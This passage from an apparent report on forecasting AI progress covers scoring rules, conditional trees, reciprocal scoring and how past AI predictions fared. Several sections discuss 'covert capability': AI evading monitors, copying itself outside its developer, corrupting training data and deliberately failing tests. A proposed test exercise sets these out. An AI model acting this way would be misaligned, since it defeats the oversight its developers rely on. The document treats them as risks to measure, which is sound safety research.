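|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.40 |

The first forecaster wins on the Brier score and the second on the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so contest organisers should choose the rule before they know any results. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

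### Scoring a range of dates

A timing forecast gives a probability for every date, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can judge all of them at once:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date *x*, and *y* is the date when it happens. The term **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it happened yet?" over all dates. If *x* is measured in years, so is the score, and a forecaster who names a single date scores the number of years they missed by.

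This score has two drawbacks for AI forecasts. The first is that it can grow without limit when a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If they give "never" a 15% chance and the event happens, every later year adds at least 0.15², or 0.0225, to their score. The scorer therefore has to stop counting at an agreed year.

The CRPS can also favour a date that the forecaster had ruled out. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that it gives better scores to outcomes near the middle of a forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. Suppose someone thinks that a capability will arrive in 2027 or 2028 if automated AI research produces it, or in 2033 or 2034 if progress stalls. They give each pair of years 50%, spread evenly. If the capability arrives at the start of 2028, they score 1.58. If it arrives at the start of 2031, which they had ruled out, they get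 a better score of 1.33. The paper recommends always including the logarithmic score, which would be infinitely bad in the second case.

### What non-arrival can show

Some evidence about which forecaster is better accumulates before the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 40%. If it has not arrived by then, the first forecaster had given that result a 90% chance and the second 60%, so the result favours the first by 1.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put 60% on the first forecaster having the better model, so this is only weak evidence against the second.

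The next table covers two forecasters over a longer period. Both forecasts are invented, and the fast one is the forecast from the first section.

| End of | Fast forecast of arrival by then | Slow forecast of arrival by then | Odds in favour of the slow forecaster if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2028 | 30% | 5% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2029 | 45% | 8% | 1.7 to 1 |
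| 2030 | 55% | 12% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2035 | 75% | 30% | 2.8 to 1 |

Each row already includes the evidence from earlier years, so the odds in different rows should not be multiplied together. After nine years without the capability, someone who began undecided between the two forecasters should be only 74% confident in the slow one. The capability's arrival would be much more informative. If it came during 2028, which the fast forecaster had given a 20% chance and the slow one 3%, the odds would immediately be 6.7 to 1 in favour of the fast forecaster.

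### Why many questions can amount to few tests

AI developments such as benchmark scores, company revenue, chip sales and the length of tasks that agents can complete tend to move together, so forecasters who ask about many of them at once to learn faster will learn less than they would from independent questions. If the largest AI companies find a better way to train models, most of the answers will come out high, and if investment collapses, most will come out low.

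*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows that the sum of a forecaster's logarithmic scores corresponds to the probability they gave to everything that happened, but only if the events are independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to each of ten events and another gives 40%, and all ten happen. If the events were independent, the results would favour the first forecaster by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the events had a single cause, so that either all or none of them would happen, the correct figure would be 1.5 to 1.

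Real questions fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* scores have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent scores:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Fifty questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them are equivalent to 3.2 independent tests, and adding more questions of the same kind could never raise that number above 3.3. A forecaster who did very well on 50 AI questions in one year may therefore have made only one good guess about the speed of AI progress. Questions that resolve in different years, or that depend on different causes, provide more independent evidence. Organisers can also ask for the probability that several events happen together, which shows whether a forecaster has noticed that the events are connected.

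Forecasters may also agree because they share the same errors. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting communities and AI laboratories have social networks and incentives in common, which can lead to correlated errors. If ten forecasters read the same analyses and talk to the same researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached their views independently.

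### Short-range indicators and past data

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers have tried several ways to get faster feedback, and the simplest is to ask about nearer events that would make the distant one more likely. For covert capability, useful questions might be how often next year a company's monitors will catch staff who play the part of a misbehaving model, or whether an agent will keep a copy of itself running outside its developer's systems for a month.

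Such questions can identify people who follow AI closely and state their confidence accurately. They are less useful for identifying who can forecast the distant event, because someone who is well calibrated on whether a model will reach a certain test score by next year may be badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) cites one study of longer forecasts, which found that on some types of question experts still beat simple extrapolation of past frequencies over 25 years, though they were much less accurate at that range than over the first two years.

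A forecaster can also test a method on the past, for example by fitting a trend to models released before 2024 and checking how well it predicts the models of 2026. Failing such a test counts against a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because the person who chose the method already knew roughly what happened and may have discarded others that fitted the past less well. People also did most of the AI research in every period available for testing, so success there would not show how well the method works once AI does most of it.

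Testing on past events is especially tricky when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may contain the answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used only questions about events after the end of every tested model's training data. Even then, a model trained on more recent data has an advantage, so a weaker model can beat a stronger one.

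### Conditional trees

Choosing useful short-range questions is hard, so McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change this estimate and said how much each would change it. Each path through a tree is a sequence of events, with a revised probability of extinction at every step.

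The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and measured how much forecasters could expect to learn from each one. A useful question must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must change the forecast. Suppose someone gives covert capability a 10% chance by some date and an indicator event a 20% chance. They would raise their forecast to 30% if the event happened and lower it to 5% if it did not. Their expected Brier score is 0.09 before they learn whether the event happened and 0.08 afterwards, so even an event that would triple their forecast is expected to remove only about 11% of their uncertainty.

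The real indicators did worse. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions alongside popular ones from forecasting sites. The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause more than a million deaths within a year without anyone intending them, and the world would respond inadequately. They expected the answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

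Experts worried about AI and sceptical superforecasters also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Both groups ranked 13 questions by how informative the answers would be. The experts ranked the question of whether a machine could match graduate students in an exam third, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. An event that one side expects to settle the argument could therefore do little to change the other side's mind. Both groups ranked power-seeking behaviour by an AI among the more informative signs, so it is a better candidate for a shared test.

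Conditional trees allow one early check. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can ask the participants for new forecasts and see whether they changed their minds by as much as they had predicted. But this tests whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would, which they could do even with a bad model of AI. The participants also found conditional forecasts difficult. Some gave answers implying that extinction together with an earlier event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. And if the condition in a question never comes true, nobody can score the answer.

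### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters against each other's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest win prizes. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to forecast the question itself as accurately as possible.

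That reasoning depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without thought, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one person will always model carefully, and everybody expects careful modelling to lead them all to the same number.

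In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within four weeks, such as the number of new COVID-19 cases and the price of oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw in which accuracy did not matter. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

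The experiment shows that people can put real effort into a question when their reward depends on other forecasters, but not that those forecasters are right about events decades away. If both teams share a mistaken belief about AI, reciprocal scoring will reward forecasters for holding it. Forecasters can also collude or make little effort, although organisers can hide who is on which team and require written reasons.

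Private information is a worse problem for AI forecasts. Someone who has seen an unreleased model fool its monitors may know more than everyone on the other team, but using that knowledge would move their answer away from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all 50 miss it. This helps when the information is public but hard to find, such as an obscure article in a foreign language. It doesn't help when the information is a secret inside a company that employs none of the 50.

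### Consistency checks

A set of forecasts can also be shown to be wrong immediately if the forecasts contradict each other. Anyone who gives covert capability a 40% chance by 2029 must give it at least 40% by 2031. Someone who gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance by 2030, and covert capability a 60% chance by then if that system arrives, must give covert capability at least 42% overall, so an answer of 30% would be inconsistent. The researchers surveyed in 2023 failed the same type of check when they gave a later date for automating every occupation than for automating every task.

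Paleka and colleagues tested language models on ten such rules. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. If a model gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the profit is:

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for answers of 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on more than half of the pairs.

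Some checks were good guides to accuracy. One tested whether the forecast chance of two events both happening equalled the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Results on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Other checks were much less useful. The check on opposites, for example, had a correlation of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered only a few forecasting systems, and part of the correlation arose because better models were both more consistent and more accurate.

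Consistent forecasts can also be useless. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including the one on opposites. A forecaster who believes that covert capability is impossible and one who expects it next year could both pass all ten. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's answers to make them consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding careless forecasts than for confirming good ones.

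### When the capability stays hidden

All these methods assume that people will eventually be able to learn the answer. The capability for covert action might exist for years without anyone noticing, because a system may not use it and tests may fail to reveal it. The date of discovery will therefore tend to be later than the date the capability first existed.

A late discovery penalises forecasters who were right. Suppose a capability first exists in November 2028 and investigators discover it in 2030. A forecaster who gave 60% to its existing by the end of 2028 should get a Brier score of 0.16. If the organisers resolve the question as "No" in January 2029, the forecaster gets 0.36 instead.

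Forecasters who expect that judges might miss the capability will lower their answers. Someone who sees a 40% chance that the capability will exist by the deadline, and a 50% chance that judges would know if it did, should see a 20% chance of a "Yes" ruling. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, 20% is their best answer even if the question asks whether the capability exists, because the rule scores forecasts against the judges' decision. Readers who take the 20% as a forecast of the capability itself will think the forecaster considers it half as likely as they actually do.

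The possibility of a catastrophe would distort the answers in the same direction, because it could leave nobody to score them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that covert capability arrives and causes a catastrophe that nobody survives, a 20% chance that it arrives without one, and a 60% chance that it does not arrive. Their honest forecast of arrival is 40%. But the forecast can be scored only if somebody survives, which has an 80% chance. Arrival accounts for a quarter of that 80%, so an answer of 25% gives the best expected score. Betting markets have the same flaw, since nobody can collect on a correct bet that civilisation will end.

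Organisers can reduce the problem, but not remove it entirely, by asking about capability at a stage when it would still be survivable, or by paying for careful reasoning as well as accuracy.

Sometimes the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. AI companies control the most informative records of how their models behave and how much research they do, including much of what METR found most useful at Anthropic. A forecaster inside a company might be able to resolve a question that everyone else considers open. Judges with access to confidential records could announce the answer without publishing the evidence, but the public would have to trust them.

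### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of danger may prompt people to prevent the danger. Suppose a respected group predicts that AI capable of large-scale covert action will be built by 2029, and AI companies respond by delaying their next models and improving their monitors. If no such AI has been built by 2030, the group will look wrong, even though its warning may be why the AI wasn't built.

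A forecast can also help bring about the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that powerful AI will arrive early could likewise attract money and researchers, or persuade a government to start its own programme.

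Forecasters can partly protect themselves by stating what they assume. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives dates for a world in which nobody deliberately slows development. Such a forecast is not scored if a slowdown happens, so the rules have to define a slowdown in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster whose date has passed could cite any delayed product or new regulation as an excuse. Listing the steps that should come before the event also helps. If the early steps happened on time and a company then stopped training its next model, the forecaster has a much better case for blaming the slowdown than one whose early steps never happened.

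Comparing two conditional forecasts will not necessarily show whether a policy would work. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks masks save lives but still expects more pandemic deaths in a world with a mask mandate than in one without, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is severe. Likewise, a forecaster might think covert capability more likely in a world where governments restrict AI training, because governments would probably act only after alarming evidence. To estimate the effect of the restrictions, a question writer should ask forecasters what would happen if governments imposed them immediately.

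### Drafting a resolution rule

Judges would have almost no basis for scoring a forecast under a rule such as "This question resolves Yes if AI capable of large-scale covert action exists by 31 December 2030." The rule doesn't specify how closely the AI is monitored, and an agent that could hide almost anything when nobody monitors it might be caught within an hour in a well-run company. The rule also doesn't specify how large the operation must be, how often it must succeed or who decides.

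One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions includes a solution to the last problem. It concerns the advanced, planning, strategically aware AI described in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking. Such a system counts as having arrived if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident one exists. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts decides. The rule is short and preserves a difficult concept, but it measures an opinion. A careful judge might be 80% sure that a hidden capability exists and have no way to become 90% sure.

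Their other questions depend on observable incidents. One resolves Yes if developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hack a computer, take control of a bank account or try to spread itself. Another can resolve Yes in several ways, including if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour. These rules are much easier to apply, but a clumsy lie in a laboratory test might satisfy the second. Both also require somebody to notice the incident, so a system that hid its actions perfectly would never meet either rule.

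A rule based on real harm would have the same weakness, and it would depend on whether a capable system was inclined to cause harm. A staged exercise avoids this by instructing the system to act covertly. An improved rule could work as follows:

1. The question resolves Yes if, by 31 December 2030, an AI system exists, released or not, that could succeed in at least half of its attempts at the exercise below.
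2. The exercise takes place in an isolated copy of a software company and lasts 60 days. Organisers tell the system to start 1,000 unauthorised copies of itself, or to corrupt the training data for the company's next model, without anyone noticing in time to stop it. No person helps it plan or hide.
3. The company's staff and monitoring match the best practice of AI developers in December 2026. The staff know that an exercise will happen at some point during the year, but not when.
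4. Five judges without financial ties to AI companies have access to unreleased models and confidential records. They publish their decision, and the evidence becomes public in 2036.
5. A real operation of at least the same size also counts if the judges find that AI planned and concealed it.
6. The judges decide at the end of 2030 and again at the end of 2033. The later decision replaces the earlier one if new evidence shows that the capability existed by the deadline.

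This version separates the capability from the inclination to use it, and the second decision allows time for late discoveries. Ten attempts would give the judges a reasonable basis for a Yes, because a system with a true success rate of 20% would have about a 3% chance of succeeding five times or more. But a system with a true rate of exactly 50% would have a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A capable system might also fail deliberately, so ten failures would be much weaker evidence than ten successes.

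Organisers also have to choose whether to fix the monitoring standard or let it rise each year. Fixing it at December 2026 makes results from different years comparable, but by 2030 real companies may have much better monitors, so a system that beats the old ones might pose little danger. Letting the standard rise would show whether AI could evade each year's monitors, but a change in the result could come from changes in the AI or in the monitors. Organisers could ask both questions and score them separately.

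The exercise would be expensive, and it could be dangerous, since the attacks on real organisations in 2026 also began as tests. Perhaps nobody will run it on the strongest models. Cancelling the question in that case would discard the forecasts about the systems that people were most afraid to test. The judges could instead publish a probability, *r*, that the capability existed, and score each forecast, *p*, by its expected Brier score:

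*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*²

If the judges settle on 60%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.28 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.24, which is the best possible score. Forecasters would then be predicting the judges' opinion, much as in reciprocal scoring. If a system had hidden its abilities well enough to fool the judges, the forecasters who had expected it to be harmless would get the best scores.

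## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and hacking, and how much money AI companies would earn. Forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been more accurate, because most people expected little change so soon and there has been little. The record contains almost no forecasts of covert capability, so anyone judging one has to rely on how accurate forecasts have been on related questions.

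### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people to forecast political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts after the last of them came due in 2022. Forecasters in both years estimated the chance that particular countries, such as Pakistan or Sweden, would declare themselves nuclear powers, and those in 1997 also forecast secessions and border changes. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

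| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the true overall frequency of change | About 0.08 | 0.13 |

The last row is the score of someone who knew in advance how often change would happen, but not where. Both groups beat that score on both subjects. Experts on nuclear weapons were clearly better than the other forecasters, while experts on borders had no advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

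*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock's team, measures how well the forecasters could tell countries apart. Given one country that became a declared nuclear power within 25 years and one that did not, the experts' forecasts would rank the pair correctly 97% of the time, and the other forecasters' 89%. These figures are impressive for such a long period, but Tetlock had deliberately chosen things that change slowly and rarely, which are much easier to forecast than AI in the 2020s. He and his colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

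Their results on nuclear war show how a good track record can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on the war questions, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. People who dismiss a rare disaster will look like the best forecasters until it happens. The same doubt applies to low estimates of AI catastrophe from people with excellent records on ordinary questions.

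Many of the forecasters also misjudged how risk builds up. A constant risk of 10% every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this.

### Old predictions about AI

Few other collections of long-range forecasts are good enough to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for them on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found that most were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would progress from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". They did not say whether a machine that could only pass an IQ test would count.

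Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. A later study found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the best-known forecasting exercises later checked the results.

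Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human thinking, the earliest from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single date and compared it with the year it was made. People most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

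Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake, and both agreed. They had mistaken a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority for one recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

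Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by profession. About 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups no longer look alike, though the data are sparse. Part of the difference may come from who enters each profession. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published dates tend to be early because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

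Forecasters have often predicted that AI was about 20 years away. Predictions like this from the 1960s were wrong, since their dates passed long ago. It is too early to call one from 2010 wrong, because 15 to 25 years after that is 2025 to 2035.

### Forecasts for 2025

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because they include numbers and deadlines. Epoch AI reviewed the results of a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

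| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
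| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated how well AI would score at fixing software faults and underestimated its hacking score by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI concluded from the forecasters' reasons that many had not extrapolated the existing trend in hacking scores. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny.

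The survey's revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. A better estimate for the end of that year would have been $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the result.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and the outcomes depended on decisions by OpenAI, which dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

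Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose calculations appear in earlier sections, came third. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue, which she expected to reach only $17 billion. Her errors were the opposite of what one would expect from the common complaint that AI improves on tests but is not very useful. In 2025, at least, well-informed people did not consistently underestimate AI's abilities.

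### Forecasts for 2026

They did worse in 2026. Todd compares several of the year's results with forecasts from LEAP, the expert panel to which he belongs:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
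| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on who made them. AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were right. Several months later, Todd predicted 32% for a year after that and was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

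Forecasts were furthest off on famous open problems in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve one, but AI solved one less than two years later. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

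In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her grades as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
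| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour story game | Probably | Make an excellent story game | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Mathematics yes, writing doubtful |

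Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that it would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December. By mid-August it had completed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, so the final count may be close to what she expected. Her estimate of the speed-up depends on how early in the year the successes came, and on judgements she partly delegated to two AI models. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

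She had also made a separate forecast of METR's longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, which is near the top of that range.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Most of these questions are answered separately, but a detailed scenario can also be tested on its overall pace. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month up to superintelligence, which it places at the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events and estimates a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

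*AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. It took six, so the valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule, at about $20 billion.

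The group's overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%. The forecasters averaged within each category and then combined the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Without the category averaging, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

Some of the individual figures depend just as much on the choice of baseline. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. AI's help to researchers seemed to be growing slowly, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

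Todd reports that the range was 70–90% by August. Some of the increase reflects real progress, such as revenue growth. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the forecasters had stopped counting predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and about computing power in late 2025. Dropping predictions can raise the average even if AI is progressing no faster.

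To convert the multiplier, *m*, into a date, divide the scenario's timing by it:

months until an event = months in *AI 2027* / *m*

In the scenario, the final acceleration from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At a constant pace, that gives these dates:

| Pace | Source of the figure | Acceleration begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
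| 65% | February, averaged by category | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of all predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of all predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of average alone therefore moves the forecast date for superintelligence by almost a year. In February the group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which shifted its own dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The rapid acceleration it recognised in November points to earlier dates, and a constant multiplier fits neither that acceleration nor the expected slowdown.

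*AI 2027* described the course of events the forecasters thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% also does not mean that their best estimates were too early. The multiplier is better for checking whether the world still resembles the scenario. In many ways it does, but the group acknowledges some clear misses. For example, it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the lead was two months at most.

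### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 12 of what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Five had come due by 15 August. Of those, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

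The other wrong forecast is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hinton now admits he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs. Hinton's advice assumed that a machine good at reading scans would soon replace the people who read them, but radiologists' employment turned out to depend on much more than that.

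In a simple count of hits and misses, Amodei's error and Hinton's are each one miss. But agents now write so much of Anthropic's code that Amodei may turn out to have been wrong by only months. Todd suggests that if the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. This rule fits recent statements about programming better than it fits Musk's prediction.

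Prominent sceptics have made large errors too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the technology writer's claim in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% year on year in the first half of 2026. Luu had also reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, in 2022 and found them generally wrong. People who become famous for strong optimism or scepticism about technology seem to be poor at predicting its timing.

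Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and in October 2026 he judged that there had been none.

### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. His evidence is strong for mathematics, programming tests and revenue. It is less clear that people underestimated AI in general, partly because of which questions he counted. He graded figures from his own 2025 article and LEAP questions he had answered himself. Such questions tend to cover what is easy to measure, which is also what AI companies find easiest to train for.

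Grading before the deadline also makes forecasts look too slow. Many of the forecasts Todd graded were for the end of 2026. Such a forecast can be graded too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be graded too high until the year is over. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for December, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. In October a grader might find three that were too low and none that were too high. Todd thinks his own prediction that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year may be too high, but it can't be counted as too high until then. Cotra's August grades have the same bias.

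Many of the misses probably have the same cause. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts for several benchmarks were all too low, and they count as only a few independent tests.

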